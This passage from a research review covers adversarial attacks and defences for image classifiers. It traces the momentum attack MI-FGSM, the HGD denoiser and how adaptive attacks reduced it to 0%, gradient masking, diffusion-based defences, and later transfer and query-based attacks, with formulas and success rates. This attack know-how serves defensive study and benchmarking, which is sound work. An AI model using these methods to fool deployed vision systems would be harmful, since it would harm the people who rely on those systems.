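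*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) supports the team's explanation. It reports that the gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions in the early steps, before the running total had settled. The paper concludes that momentum helps the gradients reach a shared direction, but that the first steps suffer because the total has not had time to build up. If so, an attack should transfer better when it builds up the total in advance, which the paper's method does with a few large preliminary steps.

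*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method raised the average success rate on 12 unseen models from 33.1% to 40.1%.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) explains the gain differently, through interactions within the noise, meaning how much the effect of changing one part of the image depends on changes elsewhere. The paper proves that momentum lowers these interactions on average and links lower interactions to better transfer. The two explanations are compatible, since a change that works only in combination with many others is probably fitted closely to one model. However, the proof covers a simplified version of the attack that averages past gradients and leaves out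 the sign function, so it does not apply directly to the winning program.

Keeping the momentum but calculating the gradient at other points can improve on the winning attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues averaged the gradients at 11 points along the direction of the previous step and added that average to the running total, which raised transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 44.5% to 72.7%. This supports the idea that a direction transfers better when it depends less on a single point on the surrogate, but it also suggests that momentum provides only part of the available benefit. The method requires 11 gradient calculations per step, which TSAIL could not have run with eight surrogates within the contest's time limit.

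The claim that has held up worst is that MI-FGSM keeps its transferability as the number of steps grows. Dong and colleagues tested this only up to ten steps. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that MI-FGSM and several attacks derived from it do best at ten steps and then get worse, while most other kinds of attack improve until about 50. They attribute the decline to an excessive build-up of old gradients, which can pull the attack away from the best direction.

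Their test put MI-FGSM at some disadvantage because they kept the step size fixed as they added steps. Under the original rule, α = ε/T, each step in a 50-step attack would be a fifth as large as in a ten-step attack. When they did adjust the step size, 50 steps came close to the ten-step result or beat it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) also finds overfitting in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and uses shrinking steps to keep transfer stable. Momentum seems to delay overfitting without preventing it.

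The evidence that momentum improves transfer is strong, and steadier update directions are probably part of the reason. It is plausible that momentum also helps the attack escape local maxima specific to the surrogate model, but none of these experiments observed this directly.

### Where the attack stands in 2026

By March 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* had reported an attack that beat the top contest entry, which used MI-FGSM, by 6.6 percentage points against the contest's leading defences and baselines.

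The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows how large the gap has become. The attacks in the table had a budget of 16 and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The benchmark's own averages include the surrogate, which nearly every iterative attack fools almost every time, so the averages below cover only the 12 unseen models, of which seven are ordinary classifiers and five are defences.

| Attack | Average, 12 unseen models | VGG-16 (older design) | ViT (vision transformer) |
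|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.7% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 21.7% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 75.7% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 90.4% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

MEF looks for regions where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the image changes a little more, and OPS applies random changes to both the image and the surrogate. MI-FGSM still clearly beats I-FGSM, but its lead over FGSM is now only about four points, compared with roughly 10 to 22 in the 2017 experiments with Inception v3 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM does especially badly on vision transformers, which process an image in patches and were hardly used for image classification in 2017. The five defences include TSAIL's contest defence, which MI-FGSM fools on 17.9% of images and OPS on 98.1%.

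Even the low averages somewhat overstate the weaker attacks' success. One adversarially trained model in the benchmark mislabels about 40% of images under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but it probably mislabels many of those images without any attack.

Researchers now use MI-FGSM mostly as a baseline and as a component of other attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, four of the six families of attack build on it by default, including those that transform the image before each gradient calculation. Many of the methods that outperform it therefore also use it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) measures its improvements against MI-FGSM, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes it among seven attacks on medical imaging models.

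Some comparisons no longer use MI-FGSM as a baseline. In *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping*, Shu, Tu and Liu (2026) test ten attacks, none of them MI-FGSM, on almost the same set of models that Dong and colleagues used. Their best attack transfers from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 94.1% of images.

The logit ensemble has lasted better. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it for its "simplicity and effectiveness". Zheng and colleagues tried 98 pairings of attacks. The strongest combined the logit ensemble with a newer method that transforms parts of the image separately, and had an average success rate of 78.5%.

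Wang, Ge and colleagues call equal weighting of the surrogates suboptimal and name four methods they consider better than a plain ensemble. Their figures give little support to this, since only one of the four has a higher average than the plain ensemble, by 0.3 percentage points, and the other three score lower.

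## The winning defence and how it was broken

TSAIL won the defence track with the *high-level representation guided denoiser* (HGD), a neural network that alters each image before it reaches a classifier. The denoiser worked well against attackers who did not account for it. In 2018, two groups of researchers included it in their attacks and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Members of the team later turned to other kinds of defence and tested them against much stronger attacks.

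### Why an ordinary denoiser fails

An obvious defence against adversarial noise is to remove it. Liao and colleagues first trained denoisers in the usual way. The network received an adversarial image x* and returned a cleaned image x̂, and training reduced the total difference between x̂ and the original x:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

They wanted to protect the classifier Inception v3. Their first denoiser, an autoencoder, compressed each image into a small summary and rebuilt the image from it. This lost so much fine detail that the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

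Their second denoiser was a *U-net*. One path through the network shrinks the image in stages, which lets it pick up larger patterns, and a second path enlarges it again. Connections between stages of the same size carry the fine detail across. The network also predicts only the noise, d̂, and subtracts it from the image, so it never has to redraw the whole picture:

x̂ = x* − d̂

With the U-net in place, the classifier still labelled 75.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, almost as many as before. But the U-net gave little protection against attacks aimed at Inception v3, alone or together with other models, with a perturbation budget of 16. It brought the attacked images 62% closer to the originals, yet the classifier labelled only 13.8% of them correctly, slightly fewer than the 14.4% with no defence.

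To find out why, the team measured how far the image's effect on each layer of the classifier differed from the original's:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the output of layer l. The difference was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was nearly as large as for an adversarial image that had not been denoised. Random noise had a much smaller effect at the top layer. Liao and colleagues call this growth *error amplification*. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 48 layers increases the relative error by 10%. An error of 1% then grows to 97%, and if a denoiser removes half of the initial error, the final error is still 48%.

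### Training on the classifier's response

HGD uses the same U-net but a different loss, which compares the classifier's response to the cleaned image with its response to the original:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Training changes only the denoiser, not the classifier. Leftover noise adds almost nothing to the training loss if the classifier ignores it, but a lot if the classifier would amplify it.

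The team built three versions of the denoiser. The *feature guided denoiser* compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which describe the image's content just before the classifier chooses a class. The *logits guided denoiser* compares the logits. The *class label guided denoiser* lowers the classifier's ordinary loss for the correct label instead of making a comparison, so it is the only version that needs labelled images.

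The table shows accuracy under each defence. The team made the black-box attacks using Inception v4, which it had not used to train the denoisers.

| Defence | Unaltered images | "White-box", budget 4 | "White-box", budget 16 | Black-box, budget 4 | Black-box, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser (U-net) | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
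| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class label guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

HGD also needed much less training than the adversarially trained classifier. It used 30,000 photographs and fewer than 30 passes through the training data, compared with 1.2 million photographs and about 200 passes. A denoiser trained for Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet itself. Another denoiser, trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes, still worked on the other 250.

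Although HGD is called a denoiser, its output differed from the original photograph by more than the adversarial image did. Liao and colleagues concluded that it partly removes the attacker's noise and partly adds helpful noise of its own. They also tested whether the pixel denoiser's corrections were simply too small. Doubling them raised accuracy on white-box attacks at budget 16 from 13.8% to 50.8%, still well below the logits-guided version's 69.2%.

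These tests used only FGSM and its iterative version, the same two attacks the team had used to train the denoiser. In the hardest black-box test, the team attacked five models at once with a budget of 16. HGD beat adversarial training by 70.5% to 50.2% against FGSM, but the two were almost level against the eight-step iterative attack, at 59.4% and 59.3%. Neither the training set nor these tests included the team's own momentum attack.

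### The contest entry

For the contest, the team trained feature guided denoisers on 14 versions of each of 15,000 photographs. One version was the original and another had random noise added, presumably to teach the denoisers to leave harmless images alone. The other 12 were made with attacks ranging from FGSM on a single classifier to attacks of up to 20 steps on eight classifiers at once. For some of these, the team applied a weak attack first and a stronger one only if the image had not yet fooled every classifier. All the altered versions used the contest's largest perturbation limit.

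The entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two had ensemble adversarial training (an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2) and two had ordinary training (a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-101). The program averaged the four classifiers' logits and chose the class with the highest average.

Averaging helps because an attacker has to fool several protected classifiers at once. In the team's black-box tests with a perturbation budget of 16, two such classifiers scored 72.2% and 73.8% individually and 75.7% when averaged.

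### Attacking the denoiser too

The quotation marks around "white-box" in the table are there because those attackers did not have full knowledge of the system. They used the gradient of the bare classifier f, although the images would first pass through the denoiser D. An attacker who knows about the denoiser follows the gradient of the two combined:

Oblivious attack: ∇ₓJ(f(x), y)

Adaptive attack: ∇ₓJ(f(D(x)), y)

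The second gradient is in principle no harder to obtain, because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network. Liao and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they write that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". An oblivious attacker does not know that there is a defence.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google's DeepMind were the first to report an adaptive attack on HGD, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They first repeated the team's oblivious test with a budget of 2, half the smallest in the contest, and measured 75% accuracy. They then attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network using *projected gradient descent*, an iterative attack that starts from a random point within the budget and trims any change that exceeds it. Accuracy fell to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of the method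 behind the contest's second-placed defence, which resizes and pads images at random, to about 1%.

Two months later, Athalye and Carlini obtained the same result using the team's published code and trained models. They used the standard attack without modification. With a budget of 4, it reduced accuracy to 0%, and when they aimed for a particular wrong label, they got it every time.

Athalye and Carlini also objected to the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker in earlier work, but only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against that. He and Athalye argued that a serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. Even a black-box attacker may know what kind of defence it is and lack only its exact parameters.

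The team does not seem to have published a reply. Both groups that re-evaluated HGD thank Liao for discussing it with them, and Uesato and colleagues also thank Liang. TSAIL's public code page, *Guided-Denoise*, presents HGD as the winning submission and does not mention the re-evaluations. Dong and Zhu came closest to an answer five years later, when they co-wrote a paper on a different defence, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023). It lists HGD among the defences that clean an image before classifying it, and says that adaptive attacks can evade most of them.

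### Gradient masking

Many other defences of the period scored highly because of gradient masking, which hides the gradient but leaves the weaknesses in place. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. Randomness can also mask gradients by making them noisy, and a very long chain of calculations can make them too small to use.

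Attackers have several ways around this. They can replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, they can average the gradient over many runs. They can also skip the gradient and compare the model's outputs for slightly different images, as Uesato and colleagues did with a method called SPSA.

SPSA can also test for gradient masking. An attacker who has the true gradient has more information than one who doesn't, and should do at least as well. If SPSA succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, the gradient is probably masked. Uesato and colleagues ran this test on an adversarially trained classifier. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA found an adversarial example that the gradient-based attack had missed.

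HGD is not a real case of gradient masking, because its gradients were available and worked. The team had simply measured its robustness with the gradient of a different system. Uesato and colleagues use a broader term, *obscurity*, which covers both problems:

Obscurity = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Here L is the model's loss under the worst possible attack, and L̂ is its loss under the attack f that the researchers used. If loss means the share of images the model gets wrong, HGD's obscurity to the oblivious attack was 75 percentage points, which was all of its apparent robustness.

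### Weighing the two results

The 95.3% in the contest and the 0% in the re-evaluations are compatible because they were measured under different conditions. Contest attackers could not see the finished defence. Liao and colleagues argue that this is usual in practice and that black-box defences are therefore more useful. Kurakin and colleagues cite HGD as evidence that denoising can work against black-box attacks, even though such defences fail against white-box attacks. Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD to 0%, but in the same paper they also count it as progress against black-box attacks.

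However, secrecy did not protect HGD from every attacker. At least one contest entry reduced it to 11.8% without access to it. Athalye and Carlini had warned that defences which fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too, and later transfer attacks support this. The best one in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues fooled HGD almost every time, so although HGD was good against the transfer attacks most people used in 2017, it is a poor defence now.

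The contest's runners-up also moved towards adversarial training. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), led by Cihang Xie of the second-placed team, moves the denoising inside the classifier and combines it with adversarial training. It says that defences that denoise pixels, including HGD, may work against black-box attacks but are vulnerable to white-box ones. The re-evaluations of 2018 explain both teams' shift towards adversarial training better than the contest result does.

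### Adversarial distributional training

In 2020, the year in which they also published a robustness benchmark, Dong, Pang and Zhu returned to defence with a variant of adversarial training. The standard method looks for the single most harmful change δ to each training image and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to resist it:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{δ_i} J(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

To keep the model from learning to resist only one attack, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single change with a probability distribution p over many harmful changes:

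min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{p_i} { E[J(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)] + λH(p_i) }

E is the average over changes drawn from p_i, and H is the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the worst change, and the method would be ordinary adversarial training.

In the simplest version, the program draws a random number for each pixel value from a bell curve and squeezes it into the range from −ε to ε. It then adjusts the centre and width of each curve to make the changes more harmful. This takes about five times as long as ordinary adversarial training because it draws five samples at each step. Two faster versions use a second neural network to produce the changes.

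The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The team ran six white-box attacks, including its own momentum attack. As Carlini and colleagues recommend, an image counted as safe only if it withstood all of them.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | All six attacks |
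|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 93.8% | 79.9% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, with projected gradient descent | 86.9% | 58.3% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial distributional | 86.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 50.6% |

The model in the second row resists FGSM on four out of five images but the full set of attacks on only one in 10,000, which shows how misleading it can be to test a defence against a single attack.

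Dong and colleagues also ran SPSA, the attack that Uesato and colleagues introduced in the paper that broke HGD. Accuracy under SPSA was 56.3%, higher than under the white-box attacks, so there was no sign of gradient masking. They then attacked the models with their own learned distributions, which did only slightly better than 20 steps of projected gradient descent. An ordinary white-box attack already targets the whole system, because the defence adds nothing in front of the classifier.

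The 2.3-point improvement is credible but modest. The method led a better-tuned version of ordinary adversarial training by only 0.8 points on the 100-step attack. The tests had become much more demanding than those for HGD, and the claimed gain was correspondingly smaller.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

By 2023 many researchers were trying diffusion models as a defence. A *diffusion model* learns to predict the noise added to an image, and can generate new images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, a 2022 method from another group, used one to clean an image before classifying it, much as HGD had used its U-net. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.3% at a budget of 8.

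Chen and colleagues, including Dong and Zhu, reduced that figure to 44.5% by calculating the exact gradient through the whole cleaning process and averaging it over ten random runs. Athalye and Carlini had earlier broken Dong and Zhu's own denoiser. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved diffusion denoiser, also challenges DiffPure's original evaluation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives ADBM's estimate as 45.8%. Chen and colleagues blame the classifier behind the denoiser, because the cleaned image still belonged to the right class but retained enough of the attack to mislead an ordinary classifier.

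Their own defence, the *robust diffusion classifier*, therefore has no separate classifier. It adds noise to the image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise once for each possible class. The prediction should be best when the class is right. If e_y is the average error for class y, the probability of that class is approximately

p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_k exp(−e_k)

With two classes and errors of 2 and 3, for example, the first class gets a probability of 73%.

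Chen and colleagues calculated that this would resist every attack in their test if the diffusion model were ideal. But their ideal model had the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images, so it had in effect been fitted to the images it was tested on. With a real diffusion model, accuracy under attack was only 35.9%.

They raised it by first moving each image slightly, within a limit of 8, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The defence does this in five steps, using nearly the same update as the 2017 momentum attack but without the sign function.

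| Defence | Unaltered images | Budget of 8 per pixel value | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 2.9% |
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 12.9% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 89.5% |

StAdv slightly distorts the shapes in an image without changing the colours. The adversarially trained model had not been trained on such changes and failed almost completely. The diffusion classifier was not trained on any attack, which probably explains why it resists both kinds. This result is more impressive than its 4.8-point lead in the middle column, which amounts to only about 24 of the 512 test images.

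Chen and colleagues tested the defence with adaptive attacks, but computing the exact gradient through all five preliminary steps would have taken too much memory. Instead, they ran the image through those steps and then computed the gradient as if the steps had changed nothing. To check this shortcut, they cut the defence down to one preliminary step, where they could compute the exact gradient. Accuracy was 69.5% with the exact gradient and 69.9% with the shortcut, a difference of two images. A further attack, designed to produce images that the preliminary steps would leave unchanged, was no more effective.

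This is good evidence that the shortcut works for one step, but weaker evidence that it works for five, because approximation errors could build up. The adaptive attacks that inventors run on their own defences have often been too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label their classifier gives to a particular image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images were correctly labelled and guaranteed against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The guarantee applies to a modified classifier that works on noisy images, and it covers only fairly small changes.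 An attacker who moves every pixel value by 8 out of 255, the limit in the earlier test, makes a change of length 1.7.

### Defence work in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion classifiers have not displaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. Diffusion models help mainly by generating extra training images. The paper also notes that diffusion denoisers are slow and that adaptive attacks can exploit their dependence on randomness.

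Zhu's group has also worked on defences against physical attacks. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends Zhu and colleagues' 2024 method for countering adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene. The system moves around to gather more views before it makes a prediction, so a patch has to work from many angles to fool it.

Dong has moved further from the contest's subject. Dong's Tsinghua University profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, lists a 2025 method that uses extra reasoning to make large language models safer, and reports its use in the safety training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The profile describes the resulting security as state of the art among commercial models but gives no figures. It presents this method and the diffusion classifier as Dong's main work on defence, and leaves out HGD.

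## Later experiments on attacking unseen models

The attack that won in 2017 rarely fooled the best defences, could not use a target model's outputs to improve, and gave its surrogate models fixed weights regardless of how much they differed. In later papers, members of the Tsinghua team worked on all three limits and reported much higher success rates, including against HGD, their own defence. Many other researchers were working on the same problems, and a team that TSAIL had beaten in the defence track published an improved version of the winning attack a year before Tsinghua did.

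### The runners-up improve the attack

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Cihang Xie's team turned the random resizing and padding from its second-placed defence into an attack called *diverse inputs*. At each step, the program calculates the gradient on either the image itself or a randomly resized and padded copy. Otherwise the attack can run as in MI-FGSM. An image that has to fool the surrogate at many sizes and positions can't depend as much on the surrogate's quirks.

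Momentum and diverse inputs helped by similar amounts, and combining them helped more than either alone. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the plain iterative attack fooled Inception v4 on 14.8% of images. Momentum raised this to 36.6%, diverse inputs to 35.5%, and both together to 63.9%.

Xie's team also rebuilt the top three contest defences and three of the organisers' baselines, and attacked them using TSAIL's winning settings.

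| Target | Winning attack | With diverse inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's defence (HGD) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim (Xie's team) | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Three baselines, average | 97.1% | 94.5% |

The paper reports an overall gain of 6.6 percentage points, but this includes the three baselines, which were all among the attack's surrogates. Only the first three rows test transfer to unseen models, and on those defences the average success rate rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. The gain was largest on the entry by Xie's own team, which uses the same kind of resizing as the attack. Against HGD, the attack still failed on four out of five images.

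### Smoothing the gradient

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues from the Tsinghua group asked why defended models were so much harder to fool than ordinary ones. Using a technique that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's decision, they found that three ordinary classifiers relied on similar regions, while four defences, including HGD, relied on different ones. The paper attributes this to how defences work, since some learn from different training images and others alter each image before classifying it. An attack made on an ordinary model would then concentrate on regions that matter less to the defence. The paper supports this with example images rather than a measurement over many photographs.

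Their remedy was to look for a change that fools the surrogate even when the image moves a little:

max Σ_{i,j} w_ij · J(T_ij(x_adv), y)

T_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights w_ij are lower for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels either way along each axis, there are 15 × 15 = 225 versions of the image, so every step would need 225 gradient calculations.

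Dong and colleagues avoided this cost by assuming that a slightly shifted image has almost the same gradient as the original. Each shifted version then contributes a copy of the original gradient, moved back by the same number of pixels. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of a grid is a *convolution*, the operation behind an ordinary blur filter:

Σ_{i,j} w_ij · ∇ₓJ(T_ij(x), y) ≈ W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y)

W is the *kernel*, the grid of weights, and ∗ is convolution. The attacker therefore needs to compute only one gradient and blur it with the kernel before the usual update. Suppose one pixel value has a gradient of −1, its neighbours on both sides have gradients of 4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The blurred gradient is ¼ · 4 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 4 = 1.5, so the pixel's value now increases along with its neighbours'. Unlike momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, this method averages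 them over nearby pixels.

The derivation is shaky, however. Dong and colleagues checked that shifting an image by up to ten pixels barely changes the loss, but their assumption concerns the gradient. If a classifier were completely insensitive to shifts, its gradient would shift with the image, and shifting it back would restore the original gradient with no blur. Insensitivity to shifts therefore can't explain by itself why blurring helps. Blurring may work because it removes fine detail that only the surrogate responds to. The contestant toshi-k had already smoothed gradients in 2017 to improve transfer, so the Tsinghua paper added the argument about shifted images and the systematic tests.

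Those tests used the contest's 1,000 development images, a perturbation limit of 16 and four ordinary surrogate models. The success rate rose with kernel size up to about 15 × 15, then levelled off. The table shows results for the top three contest defences and the average over all eight defences tested.

| Attack | HGD | Xie's team | Anil Thomas | Average, eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
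| Momentum and diverse inputs | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Momentum and smoothing | 73.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| All three | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

Smoothing nearly doubled the momentum attack's success against HGD. This may be because the attacks the team used to train HGD all produced fine-grained noise, so the denoiser had little training in removing smooth patterns. The attacker needed no knowledge of the defences, and Dong and colleagues concluded that current defences, including their own, were "far from real security".

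Their best attack also depended on the method from Xie's team. Both teams used test images from the contest and tried to fool the same three leading defences. The contest had made the images and defences available to everyone, so their use is a sign of the contest's influence on the field rather than of any particular effect of winning it.

### Adding queries

A transfer attack provides no way to detect when the surrogate's gradient is misleading. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), Cheng, Dong and colleagues combined a surrogate with queries to the target model, whose outputs could correct the surrogate's gradient.

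Their starting point was a query-based attack that estimates the target's gradient by trying small random changes:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ_i [(J(x + σu_i, y) − J(x, y)) / σ] · u_i

Each u_i is a random direction of length 1, σ is a small step size and q is the number of queries. The bracketed term measures how steeply the loss rises along u_i, so directions that raise the loss quickly count for more in the average.

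Estimating the gradient from random queries is difficult because images have so many pixel values. An Inception v3 image has 268,203, so almost any random change to them is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 50 random queries, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 to the true gradient, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues tilted the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient v:

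u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i

Here r_i is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives the surrogate. If λ is 1, the attack uses the surrogate alone. The paper derives the best value of λ from the number of queries, the number of pixel values, and α, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it with one query along v and about ten more in random directions.

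Under this formula, even a poor surrogate is useful. With 50 queries on an Inception v3 image, the attacker should skip the queries and follow the surrogate once α reaches about 0.02. If α is 0.01, the best λ is only 0.013. In the experiments, the surrogate helped most early on and λ fell as the attack proceeded, so the method begins more like a transfer attack and relies increasingly on queries.

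Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and allowed up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. They limited the total length of the change to the equivalent of changing every pixel value by about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. "Coarse noise" means the attack changes whole blocks of pixels together, an existing technique that reduces the number of directions to search.

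| Target | Random directions | With surrogate | Coarse noise | Coarse noise with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

All four versions succeeded on at least 97% of images. The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43–61%, or by 29–46% if the attack already used coarse noise. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, whose design is similar to the surrogate's.

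HGD was harder to attack. Random directions fooled it on 50.3% of images within the query limit, and adding the surrogate raised this only to 51.4%. Coarse noise, which varies little from pixel to pixel, reached 83.7% without the surrogate and 89.6% with it. HGD had shown the same weakness to such noise in the smoothing experiments. The surrogate helped more against the random resizing defence from Xie's team, raising success from 19.5% to 60.4%.

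Researchers outside Tsinghua also used surrogates to guide queries. Cheng and colleagues cite another attack that did so for targets that reveal only a label, and an independent paper that applied a similar idea to optimisation in general. The main addition by Cheng and colleagues was the formula for λ, with which the attack on Inception v3 needed 745 queries, compared with 1,021 when λ was fixed at 0.05.

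The method works only if the target returns enough information for the attacker to calculate the loss, which a label alone does not provide. The published tests covered only non-targeted attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), by other researchers, found that with few queries the method almost never made the target output a chosen label. The paper's own attack, which combined queries with ten surrogate models, did so on 98% of images for one target.

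The Tsinghua group kept working on query-based attacks. Dong's Tsinghua page lists a 2021 journal version of the method and a 2024 paper that uses a surrogate model to guide Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching with few trials.

### Weaknesses that surrogates share

The contest attack averaged its surrogates' logits. If most surrogates are ordinary classifiers and only one resembles the target, the majority can outweigh the most useful one. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for images that exploit a weakness common to all the surrogates.

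Let L_i be the attacker's loss on model i, which is low when the model is fooled, and let p_i be the nearest image at which that loss reaches a minimum. Close to p_i, the loss is approximately

L_i(x) ≈ L_i(p_i) + ½ (x − p_i)ᵀ H_i (x − p_i)

H_i describes how sharply the loss curves around p_i. The attacker wants the last term to be small, which it is when the loss is flat or x is close to p_i. Chen and colleagues call an image a *common weakness* if it has both properties for the whole set of models. Flatness is useful because an unseen model will have its minimum in a slightly different place. If the loss curves sharply, even that small shift can raise it enough that the image no longer fools the model.

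Their *common weakness attack* (CWA) first moves the image a little in the direction that weakens the attack and calculates the next gradients there, which favours flat regions of the loss. It then takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, instead of averaging the surrogates. The paper shows that this favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree. Finally, CWA adds the combined movement to a running total, as in MI-FGSM.

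With a perturbation budget of 16, Chen and colleagues attacked six surrogates (four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models) and tested the resulting images on 31 other models. They report that CWA beat the 2017 momentum attack by about 30 percentage points on leading defences. CWA fooled HGD, whose underlying classifier was not among the surrogates, on 95.6% of images, compared with 76.2% for the momentum attack. CWA reached 98.7% when combined with another group's method, which alters the frequencies in the image.

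Some other gains are less informative about unfamiliar targets. For XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained vision transformer, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 71.7%, but one surrogate was a smaller XCiT that was also adversarially trained. CWA was evidently much better at using a relevant surrogate, and Chen and colleagues give the same explanation. They also report success rates of 100% against four randomised defences and 97.5% against DiffPure. All of these defences protected a ResNet-50, the same design as two of the surrogates.

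Each CWA step takes twice as much computing time as a momentum step, so Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps to make the comparison fair. CWA beat the other attacks even when it had only five steps. It also worked against object detectors, which locate objects in a picture. The team used two detectors to make adversarial patches and tested them on six others. The mean detection score on those six was 37.4 out of 100 with the usual averaging method and 12.4 with CWA.

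The same experiments cast doubt on whether the 2019 smoothing result holds generally. With these surrogates, smoothing did slightly worse than momentum alone against HGD (73.5% versus 76.2%) and against the random resizing defence (91.5% versus 96.3%), probably because two of the surrogates were now adversarially trained. In the 2019 paper, Dong and colleagues had noted that ordinary models have noisy gradients, while defended models have gradients that follow the visible shapes in the image. If a surrogate's gradient is already fairly clean, smoothing it may remove useful detail.

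Here too, other researchers were working on the same problem. A 2022 attack by Xiong and colleagues had already tried to reduce disagreement between surrogates, and it fooled HGD on 85.5% of images in the Tsinghua group's tests. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), also from outside the group, develops a general theory of attacks that use several surrogates. It finds a trade-off between how vulnerable the surrogates are to the image and how diverse their responses are, so an attacker can't simply maximise both.

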